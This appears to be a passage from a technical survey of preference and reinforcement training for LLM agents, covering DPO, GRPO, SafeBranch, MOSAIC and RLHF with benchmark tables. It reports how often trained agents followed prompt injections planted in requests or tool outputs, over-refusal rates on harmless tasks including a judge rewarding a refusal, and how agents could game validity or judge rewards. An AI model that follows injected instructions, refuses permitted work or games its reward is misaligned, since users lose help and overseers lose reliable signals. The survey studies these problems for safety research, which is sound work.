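| Without varied formats or inserted mistakes | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| Without comparisons | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Without the imitation term during comparisons | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| Without imitation training beforehand | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An agent that had not first learned by imitation wrote tool calls that the test could not parse, so its preferences between actions made no difference. Imitation with varied formats accounted for most of the gain on this benchmark, since plain imitation scored only 57.1%. Comparisons mattered much more on τ-bench, where varied formats alone raised the 9B model from 21.7% to 23.8% and adding comparisons raised it to 41.4%.

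The method can only compare actions in situations that the expert reached. An expert who never deletes the photos provides no example of what to do after deleting them, such as stopping and telling the user. The method also treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, even if it would have worked just as well. If the expert asks about the photos and the agent proposes checking for a backup first, the backup check becomes the rejected action.

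*PivotRL* (2026) instead rewards any action that serves the same function as the expert's. It also concentrates training on turns where the agent's sampled actions lead to widely varying results. On agentic coding tasks, it was competitive with reinforcement learning on complete runs while generating a quarter as many turns. NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters.

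### Finding a change that rescues a failed run

Critical Step Optimization starts from the agent's own failed runs and checks whether a different action would have led to success. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose five alternative actions at each step of a failed run. The same model scored the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step became a candidate if the original action scored below 0.45 and at least one alternative scored above 0.65.

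The researchers then put each promising alternative into the run in place of the original action and let the agent itself finish the task. If the final answer was correct, the alternative and the original action became a preference pair. Having the agent finish the run ensures that it can use the better action, since even a good search query is a poor training example if the agent cannot interpret the results.

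The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that could search the web, read files and use other tools. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of research questions, 103 from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DeepSearch. IPR is a 2024 method that estimates the value of each step by having the agent continue from that step several times.

| Training | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.9% | 23% |
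| ETO | 38.9% | 22% |
| Single steps labelled by an AI judge | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR | 44.6% | 24% |
| Critical Step Optimization | 49.5% | 29% |

Critical Step Optimization beats IPR by about five questions on each test and ETO by more. ETO got worse with repeated training, as it had in Song and colleagues' experiments. On the easiest GAIA questions, ETO fell below imitation by the third round, while Critical Step Optimization reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there.

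Running the alternatives to the end, rather than relying on the judge's scores alone, raised the GAIA score from 43.6% to 49.5%, even though it cut the number of pairs from 4,126 to 671. Running alternatives to the end without first filtering them by the judge's scores produced 1,967 pairs and a score of 48.5%. The judge therefore mainly saved work, and the labels improved because the alternatives were run to the end.

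The best pairs combined the stronger model's successful action with the agent's failed one. GAIA accuracy was 42.7% when both actions came from the agent and 46.6% when both came from the stronger model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an agent's own likely mistakes are safer to use as rejected examples than actions it would rarely take.

Collecting the pairs used about 168 million tokens per round, in addition to the agent's original runs. ETO used 212 million because the stronger model had to solve whole tasks. But each check still runs to the end of the task, which would slow live training.

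Success after an alternative action does not prove that the original action was a mistake, because the agent's behaviour varies between attempts. Suppose the agent has a one-in-five chance of succeeding from some point, whichever action it takes there. Trying five alternatives once each would then produce at least one success 67% of the time. A stricter test would also repeat the original action and compare success rates, as Zhang's definition requires.

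*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar test to evaluate a method for diagnosing failed runs. Depending on the benchmark, the researchers found a change that turned failure into success for 68% to 84% of the steps the method identified as causes.

### Rewinding an unsafe run

Credit assignment matters particularly for safety because a run can complete its task and still contain one dangerous action. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that plans household tasks in a simulator, where the hazards include leaving a stove on or touching an electrical outlet with wet hands.

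In one task, the agent has to clean an electric fan and proposes wiping it with a wet towel while it is running. A safety rule in the simulator catches this before it happens. GPT-4o looks at the scene and advises turning the fan off first. With this advice, the agent chooses again in the same state and switches off the fan, and the two choices form a pair.

Other hazards, such as a tap left running, appear only at the end. GPT-4o then decides which step caused the hazard, and the simulator returns to that step so the agent can choose again. GPT-4o also checks that the new action is possible, removes the hazard and still helps with the task. The researchers also reviewed the pairs and kept 475 for training.

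The training data omit GPT-4o's advice, so the agent has to learn the safe choice from the situation alone. When Lee and colleagues left the advice in, safe success on their main test fell from 0.281 to 0.138, because the agent had learned to depend on help it no longer received.

That test used 32 tasks from IS-Bench, a benchmark of household hazards. The researchers also created 147 variants with an extra object in the scene and 138 in which the task involved an unfamiliar object. Safe success means completing the task and meeting all its safety conditions.

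| Training | IS-Bench, task success | IS-Bench, safe success | Extra object, safe success | Unfamiliar object, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Trajectory-level DPO, both runs successful | 0.594 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| Imitation | 0.594 | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| SafeBranch | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

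The agent learned almost nothing about safety from pairs of whole runs, even when both runs completed the task. When asked to put a peach from the fridge onto a dirty plate, the agent trained on these pairs didn't wipe the plate. The imitation agent wiped it, but then kept trying to place the peach and never finished. The SafeBranch agent wiped the plate, placed the peach, closed the fridge and stopped.

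The advantage over imitation is much less certain. On IS-Bench, the scores of 0.281 and 0.219 correspond to nine and seven safe successes out of 32 tasks. Lee and colleagues trained each version once and used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved copy to report, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The lead in safe success was also only about one task with extra objects and five with unfamiliar ones.

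SafeBranch avoided more of the individual hazards than imitation, meeting 59% of safety conditions with extra objects, compared with 39%, and 80% with unfamiliar objects, compared with 69%. The imitation agent learned from the same corrected actions but not from the rejected ones. Much of the safety improvement therefore seems to come from finding the dangerous step and a good action for it, and less from comparing that action with the rejected one.

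Overall task success fell from 21 tasks to 19 on IS-Bench, and by eight to eleven percentage points on the variants. The trained agent was also less safe than an untrained agent with GPT-4o checking every step, which scored 0.406 on IS-Bench. That arrangement calls a second model throughout every task, whereas SafeBranch does so only while collecting the pairs.

### Comparing groups of actions

Some actions are useful only together. For example, opening a fridge achieves nothing unless the agent then takes out the apple it came for. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun et al., 2025) therefore compares short groups of actions, using a method called Hierarchical Preference Learning.

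GPT-4o divides each expert run into groups of actions, one for each subtask, such as finding an object or using an appliance. From the start of each subtask, the agent produces its own group of the same length. The algorithm estimates each group's value by letting the agent continue from the end of the group five times and averaging the outcomes. Training combines imitation with DPO on groups, single steps and whole runs. It begins with short groups where the expert's actions were clearly better, then adds longer groups and comparisons where the difference is smaller.

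Averaging five continuations gives a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 22 percentage points. The chances of success after two single actions often differ by less than this. They can differ more between two groups of actions, so comparing groups should produce fewer wrong labels.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and a database-query benchmark. These are average scores for a 7-billion-parameter model:

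| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole runs) | 63.5 |
| IPR (single steps) | 63.8 |
| Hierarchical, groups of three actions | 66.3 |
| Hierarchical, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |

Comparing single steps was barely better than comparing whole runs here, whereas IPR beat ETO by almost six points in Li, Zeng and colleagues' GAIA test. The value of a finer comparison evidently depends on the task and on how accurately the method labels the steps. Removing the group comparisons lowered scores more than removing either of the other two kinds. The order of training also helped, since the average fell by 2.5 points without it in a separate test, which is most of the method's lead over ETO and IPR.

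The paper also has a theorem that comparing groups can greatly reduce noise while adding little bias. The theorem requires later rewards to count for less, and the necessary group length grows quickly as this discounting weakens. With β = 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives groups of 29 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 528 steps for 0.99. Expert runs in ALFWorld take about ten steps, and the only reward comes at the end. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

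*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines two levels, but uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. At each decision, it mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the agent's response was. Its method had the highest average success among those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

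### When the decisive step is hard to find

Methods that look for the decisive step often choose the wrong one. In *FALAT* (2026), the best version of a search method found the exact step in 46.0% of failed runs from automatically generated multi-agent systems and 29.1% of those from hand-designed ones. Its wrong answers were usually a few steps away, which is close enough for a developer debugging an agent, but a preference pair built one step too early could penalize a good action.

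These measurements are uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a standard benchmark have several acceptable answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple predictors that did not check one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on three benchmarks. A high score may therefore come from clues such as the wording or position of the faulty step.

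Sometimes two steps are jointly responsible for a failure. Suppose the laptop agent moves the photos to the trash and then empties it. Changing either step would save the photos, so a test that changes one step at a time assigns the full loss to each. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows this overcounting in a simulated run with two interacting steps, whose separate effects added up to more than the true total.

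In other cases, every step looks safe on its own. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then leaks them in an email. Comparing two single actions can still help if both come with the full history, because the agent can learn not to send that email after reading that document. In SafeBranch, explaining the danger required an earlier action or state in 390 of 743 candidate pairs. After rewinding, the agent's new choice avoided the hazard in 255 of them.

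History does not help when there is no particular point where the agent should have acted differently. The laptop agent might ask the user 20 questions that are each reasonable, but the user would still prefer a run with only three. A label on the whole run captures that preference directly.

Critical Step Optimization, SafeBranch and Hierarchical Preference Learning also have to resume a run from the middle, so, like Ko and colleagues' method, they have trouble with actions that can't be undone. Giving the model the same text history does not undo what its actions changed outside the text. For physical robots, Lee and colleagues suggest having a person or a safety monitor stop a dangerous action before it happens and supply a safe alternative. In the laptop example, the user could block the deletion and tell the agent to ask first, which would produce the same pair without losing the photos.

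## Comparing new trajectories while the agent trains

A fixed set of preference pairs records how an agent behaved when someone collected them. Suppose the laptop agent trains on pairs in which the good run asks about the photos and the bad run deletes them. Soon it almost always asks, so it learns little more from those pairs. It may also have started making a different mistake that none of the pairs covers, such as clearing a video editor's cache while the user has a project open. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this problem a distribution shift. When the pairs come from other models, training on them becomes less effective as the agent changes.

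The usual remedy is to compare new runs. ETO collects and compares them between rounds of training, while live reinforcement learning collects them for every update or every few updates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) places these approaches on one scale according to how often the model generating the runs is updated. In its experiments, one copy of the model trains while another generates runs, and the number of updates before the generating copy receives the new weights varies. DPO can work anywhere on this scale because it can learn from old runs, but GRPO in its standard form needs runs from the current agent.

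### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems. For each task, the algorithm does the following:

1. The current agent attempts the task several times, for example four or sixteen.
2. A program or an AI judge gives each rollout a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout is above or below the group's average reward r̄, in units of the group's standard deviation s:

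$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

4. Training makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those in rollouts with negative advantages less probable.
5. The updated agent produces the next set of rollouts.

Suppose one of four laptop runs asks about the photos and earns a reward of 1, while the other three delete them and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the good run and −0.58 for each bad one. The update favours the good run over the bad ones even though nobody labelled a pair. If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from that task.

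PPO, the older method, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it needs no second network. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on school-level problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

The full objective, which *DAPO* (2025) writes out, also limits how far one batch can move the agent:

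$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here |τᵢ| is the number of tokens the agent wrote in rollout i, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent produced the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a good rollout more than 20% more probable than before doesn't increase the objective further. The last term penalizes distance from the reference policy. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training on a good rollout that lists the folders twice also reinforces the unnecessary second listing.

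### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

When each rollout either succeeds or fails, GRPO's update has a simple form. Let p be the share of the group that succeeds, g⁺ the average gradient of the log-probability of the successful rollouts, and g⁻ the same average for the failed ones. Without the clipping, the reference penalty and the averaging over tokens, the update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(g^+-g^-\big)$$

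Wu, Ma and colleagues (*It Takes Two*, 2025) and Truong and colleagues both derive this form. Pairing every successful rollout with every failed one and averaging the differences between their gradients gives g⁺ − g⁻. DPO also raises the probability of one run and lowers that of the other in each pair, so both methods use the same comparisons.

DPO and GRPO weight those comparisons differently. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate its two runs. GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, which depends on how evenly the group is split between successes and failures. The weight is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed, 0.43 when one in four does, and 0 when all or none do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares three ways of handling the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division,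 and DAPO discards groups where it is 0. Without the division, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. A task that the agent solves once in sixteen attempts then has about a quarter of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with about half under GRPO.

If GRPO learns by contrasting good and bad rollouts, it may not need large groups to estimate an average reward. Wu and colleagues tested this with groups of only two rollouts. When one succeeds and the other fails, their advantages are 1 and −1. When both succeed or both fail, the pair gives no signal. Across three small models and two mathematics training sets, this version achieved 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with one-eighth as many rollouts and about a fifth of the training time.

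*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the case when it describes groups of two as matching or exceeding groups of sixteen on most benchmarks. Groups of two had lower average accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, though usually by less than two points. Wu and colleagues also tried code and geometry problems but not agents that use tools. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in ten, a group of two contains both a success and a failure only 18% of the time, so the agent would learn nothing from most of its long and expensive rollouts.

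The two methods also optimize for different final policies. DPO's derivation starts from the policy that multiplies each run's reference probability by an exponential of its return. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that GRPO leads to a different policy, partly because it divides by the standard deviation and partly because of how it calculates the reference penalty. Because the division removes the size of reward differences, a trivial difference can have as much influence as an important one. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

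Truong and colleagues argue that DPO offers the benefits of GRPO without repeated sampling, although their own method produces four new rollouts for every task. It subtracts small penalties for tool calls and length from the score for a correct answer, then pairs the highest-scoring rollout with the lowest. On GAIA, plain trajectory-level DPO scored 21.3%, well below the 33.1% for Flow-GRPO (a version of GRPO for agents with several modules), even though both use the same comparisons.

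They then matched similar steps in the two runs and compared the actions there, which raised the score to 36.2%. Giving less weight to pairs that the agent already ranked correctly raised it to 41.7%. Their final method also beat Flow-GRPO on all nine other benchmarks.

### MOSAIC: comparing every pair in a group

GRPO needs a reward for each rollout, which an AI judge can supply by comparing rollouts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, from Microsoft Research, uses this approach in MOSAIC, a method for training agents to use tools safely.

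At each step, a MOSAIC agent writes a plan and may then write a separate safety check, in which it considers risks such as irreversible effects or suspicious instructions in a tool's output. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. It refuses through a tool call that includes a reason and ends the run. Training therefore affects when the agent checks for danger and when it refuses, as well as how it does the task.

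The agents trained on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 harmful and harmless tasks in simulated environments. The agent attempted each task four times, and GPT-4o compared the full rollouts in all six pairs. These comparisons determined the rewards, rather than the benchmark's safety labels. A rollout earned 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its total fell between 0 and 3. GPT-4o had instructions to prefer immediate refusal of harmful tasks and helping in borderline cases.

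Suppose all four laptop runs are bad. Run A deletes one old photo album without asking, runs B and C delete the whole archive, and run D deletes the archive and the user's thesis. Run A wins all three of its comparisons and scores 3. Runs B and C each beat D, lose to A and tie with each other, so they score 1.5. Run D scores 0. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.06, which gives these advantages:

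| Run | Judge that compares pairs | Advantage | Judge that labels each run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.41 | Inappropriate | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | Inappropriate | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | Inappropriate | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1.41 | Inappropriate | 0 |

The pairwise judge provides a signal where the single-run judge provides none. But the signal makes run A more probable, even though run A deletes photos without permission. This is useful only if the agent later produces a run in which it asks for permission, which the judge would then rank above run A.

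The example assumes that the runs are equal in format and length. MOSAIC also adds up to two points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. When the judge declares every pair a tie, these terms alone determine the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in length as influential as a real difference in safety. Such all-tie groups become more likely as training continues, since the share of ties rose from about 50% to 75% in one training run.

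Some of the judge's scores were also questionable. In one group from the actual training, the user made a harmless request for a summary of research on sound therapy. The rollout that read the available research file scored 2.5, but one that refused the request scored 2.0, higher than two that answered from general knowledge. On the judge's scores alone, the refusal has an advantage of 0.63, so training would reinforce it. In one training run, the judge also preferred whichever rollout it read first about 60% of the time. The researchers randomized the order so that this bias wouldn't favour any particular rollout on average, but it still adds noise to the rewards.

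### Which models became safer?

The researchers trained four open models and tested them on tasks from other benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks and similar harmless ones, and its harm score runs from 0 to 1. Agent Security Bench tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect). The table shows each result before and after training.

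| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% | 34% → 39% |
| Direct injections followed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% | 31% → 26% |
| Indirect injections followed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% | 30% → 18% |
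| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

The effect depended on how the model behaved beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B became safer on every measure of harm. Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks, became more helpful but less resistant to attacks. Qwen3-30B resisted injections better but completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

Qwen3-4B nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks it completed while refusing more of them on AgentHarm. Its turns also became about a quarter as long, so some of its improvement may come from the length penalty. The researchers did not train a version without it. After training, Qwen3-4B wrote a separate safety check on only 0.1% of turns, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-7B.

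In a test of whether agents leak private information, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 32% to 26% and its answers became more helpful. Phi-4's rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its answers became less helpful, and leakage among its helpful answers hardly changed.

The format has a large effect even without training. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool, it went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing 92%. It also started refusing 19% of the harmless ones.

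### Did the pairwise judge make the difference?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a judge that labelled each rollout appropriate or inappropriate. They also repeated the pairwise training six more times to measure how much the results varied between runs.

| Measure | Untrained | Single-run judge | Pairwise judge, main run | Pairwise judge, six further runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
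| Harmful tasks refused | 74% | 79% | 87% | 75% to 94% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% | 10% | 15% | 8% to 31% |
| Direct injections followed | 55% | 51% | 42% | 29% to 56% |
| Indirect injections followed | 40% | 44% | 33% | 25% to 43% |
| Quality on harmless tasks it attempted | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.62 |

The main pairwise run did better than the single-run judge on every measure except refusals of harmless tasks. But most of the differences are no larger than those among the six identical pairwise runs. Only the single-run judge's results for indirect injections and quality on harmless tasks fall outside the range of those runs, and only narrowly. This is modest evidence for pairwise judging, especially as the researchers trained with the single-run judge only once.

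The reduction in harm is better supported, because all seven pairwise runs had lower harm scores than the untrained model. Resistance to injection improved on average, but one of the seven runs was slightly worse than the untrained model on direct injections and another was worse on indirect ones. The other three models had only one training run each, so their smaller changes could be due to chance.

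The safety check made a clearer difference. A version trained without it refused 59% of harmful tasks, less than any of the seven MOSAIC runs, although it followed fewer indirect injections. When Kimi-K2, an open model, replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the agent kept most of the safety improvement but refused 24% of harmless tasks.

### Preferring runs with fewer failed actions

Rollouts with the same result can also differ in how many actions failed. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such failures matter once the agent moves on to other actions. When a tool rejects a command, the command and the error message stay in the text the agent reads before each later decision.

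They tested this in ALFWorld by pausing runs and inserting failed commands that left the environment unchanged. The agent then continued from the same state with the same number of actions remaining. One inserted failure lowered its success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, so only 1.9 to 3.8 points of each drop came from the failures themselves.

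Wang and colleagues therefore trained agents to prefer runs with a higher share of valid tool calls. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, calculates one GRPO advantage from task success and another from this share, then combines them:

$$A=(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{success}}+\lambda\,A_{\text{valid}}$$

Suppose four rollouts all succeed, with 100%, 80%, 80% and 60% of their tool calls valid. Their success advantages are all 0, but their validity advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With λ = 0.5, the final advantages are 0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71. Like pairwise judging, scoring validity can provide a signal when every rollout has the same outcome, but it doesn't require a judge because the tools already report errors.

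The table compares the method with two others, one that trains on task success alone and one that adds the valid share to the reward before calculating a single advantage. The tasks are solving mathematics problems with code (ReTool), reading charts with visual tools (OpenThinkImg) and doing simulated household chores (ALFWorld). The last column shows how much of the agent's history consisted of failed actions and their error messages.

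| Task and model size | Success reward only | Validity added to reward | Separate advantages | Failed text, success only → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 1.8% → 0.9% |
| ReTool, 8B | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 0.8% → 0.6% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 3.4% → 1.5% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% | 1.1% → 0.8% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 23.7% → 10.1% |
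| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 8.7% → 2.8% |

Separate advantages gave the highest success rate in all six settings. The gains were largest where the share of failed text fell most, but that drop probably explains only part of them. On ReTool, failed text had never taken up more than 2% of the history, yet the success rate rose by three to four points. The agents may also have learned which commands each environment accepts, which would help them directly.

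A valid action can still be the wrong one. If both laptop runs free 5 GB, this method would favour a run that deletes the photo archive without an error over one that asks first but makes a failed call, such as trying to open a protected folder. An agent could also raise its share of valid calls by adding harmless ones, since one failure in ten calls scores better than one in two.

### Fresh rollouts or fixed pairs?

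*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that preference training often works better on fresh samples than on fixed ones. Fresh rollouts contain the agent's current mistakes, which are also the safest to use as negatives. But they take a lot of compute to generate, as Chen and Yuille's comparison of GRPO with Agentic-DPO showed.

*OffSeeker* (2026) avoids live training for research agents because of this cost. It had an imitation-trained agent attempt each task several times, then paired the two highest-scoring runs with the two lowest. This produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO, and the agent did not need to search the web during that training.

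New rollouts also need labels that are accurate for new behaviour. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled replies to train a larger one, and training on a fixed dataset worked consistently better than training on fresh replies. As the larger model changed, its replies became less like those the small model had learned to judge, so the labels became less accurate. The experiment used single replies, but an AI judge could have the same problem when an agent discovers a new strategy.

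With fixed pairs, people can check the labels for such errors and remove bad pairs before training begins, as they did for SafeBranch. In MOSAIC, 80 updates required 1,920 comparisons, and the judge had to finish each batch before the next update. People could not check long desktop recordings at that rate.

Developers can also reuse recent rollouts for several updates. Yao et al. argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that updates like GRPO's can learn from older data if the algorithm limits how far each update moves the policy and developers choose or weight the data deliberately. Reusing rollouts reduces the number of new runs, but each new run still needs an environment where the agent can act.

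During live training, the agent carries out its mistakes. MOSAIC trained its agents in simulated environments, where deleting a file does no harm. A laptop agent would need a simulated computer with realistic folders and a simulated user to answer its questions. A developer without one would have to train on recorded runs, because the first of four attempts to free space on a real laptop could delete the user's photos.

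## How this relates to other kinds of human feedback

Chatbots are the best-known systems trained on human preferences, and many of the methods for training agents come from chatbot training. A chatbot's reply is also a kind of trajectory, but nothing happens outside the model while it writes the reply. People can also show an agent what they want by doing the task themselves, rating a run or editing the agent's work.

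### How chatbots learned from preferences

InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022, set the pattern for later chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts. GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text, learned to imitate these replies. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
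2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies. One ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned to predict them.
3. PPO trained the model to increase the predicted reward on about 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model.

The contractors preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they had not been trained on, compared with 72% for the other contractors. But Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors often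 had to guess what someone else wanted. A contractor comparing laptop runs would also have to guess if they didn't know what the photos mean to their owner.

The whole procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how it changed in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. By 2024, open recipes used imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with outcome checks. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made that last stage the main one. Several developers now train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, code and tool use, then merge them into a general model, which produces its own outputs and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token.

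Human preferences play a smaller part in these recipes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly", and developers often skip it for agents. Mellum 2's developers, for example, did not need a noisy reward model because a program could check every training prompt (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes a category called human preference, but an AI judge does the scoring.

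*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe with eight stages, three of which train the model as an agent. RLHF comes last because its reward, a judge's opinion of open-ended work, is the easiest to game, and this order limits how long the model trains on it. RLHF raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on three tests of web search and hard questions, which the previous stage targeted, stayed level or fell by up to 2.6 points. The recipe used no new human annotation.

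### One decision or many?

Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup a "bandit environment". The model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a reward, and then the episode ends, so the whole reply counts as one decision.

A language model writes one token at a time, so Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. They point out that standard RLHF mixes this view with one that treats the whole reply as a single action. The reward model scores the complete reply, and RLHF assigns that score to the last token, but PPO estimates a value at every token.

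DPO began with the single-decision reading, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it fits the other one too. For the best policy, each token satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, and V\* is the value of the text so far, as in Xiong and colleagues' formula for agents. Summing the single-token version over a complete reply gives that formula without the term for luck. In the single-token version, each log-ratio is the reward for its token plus the change in value from adding that token.

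To see whether a trained model's log-ratios behave this way, the researchers used DPO to train a small model to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. Both errors stood out in the token scores, which changed little elsewhere, even though each training label had applied to a whole summary.

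This suggests that labels on whole outputs can teach a model which parts were at fault. The evidence is only a handful of examples, though, and the summaries were only a few sentences long. Rafailov and colleagues hope that DPO on complete agent runs could teach good exploration in the same way. ETO's gains over imitation give this some support, but in the SafeBranch tests, training on pairs of whole runs taught the agent almost nothing about safety.

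### What changes when the model acts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes reinforcement learning for language models as having no random environment. That is true of a chat reply but not of an agent with tools, which differs in several ways:

- The environment answers back, so a bad result is not always the agent's fault. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on agents that work at the command line, outlines a training design that sorts failures by cause. The agent learns from its own errors, while training ignores faults in the environment and holds back runs where the check itself was broken.
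- Some actions are irreversible, whereas a developer can generate nine chat replies to one prompt and throw eight away.
- Runs are long, so a single score may cover a hundred actions instead of a few paragraphs.
- Harm can happen in the middle of a run and leave no trace in the final message, whereas a person who reads a chat reply has seen everything the chatbot did.

### The chatbot recipe in a video game

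In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the full chatbot training procedure to an agent that plays *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for the Xbox. Players start at one of four points on a small island and use one of three jump pads to reach the main map. Human players use all three pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always used the one they chose. The agent saw only the screen and used the same buttons and joysticks as a human player. A good run took about ten seconds.

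1. A network learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of runs, whereas an agent acting at random never did.
2. The network then imitated 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad. This raised the figure to 89%.
3. The agent produced new runs, and a program ranked 1,000 of them for training. Runs to the chosen pad came first, runs to another pad second and failures last, with faster runs ahead within each group.
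4. A reward model learned from pairs of these runs. It used the agent's own network to interpret the screen, and about 100 comparisons were enough for it to rank over 90% of new pairs correctly. A version without the agent's network did worse at every dataset size.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on 9,600 further runs, about a day of play, with a single reward for each complete run.

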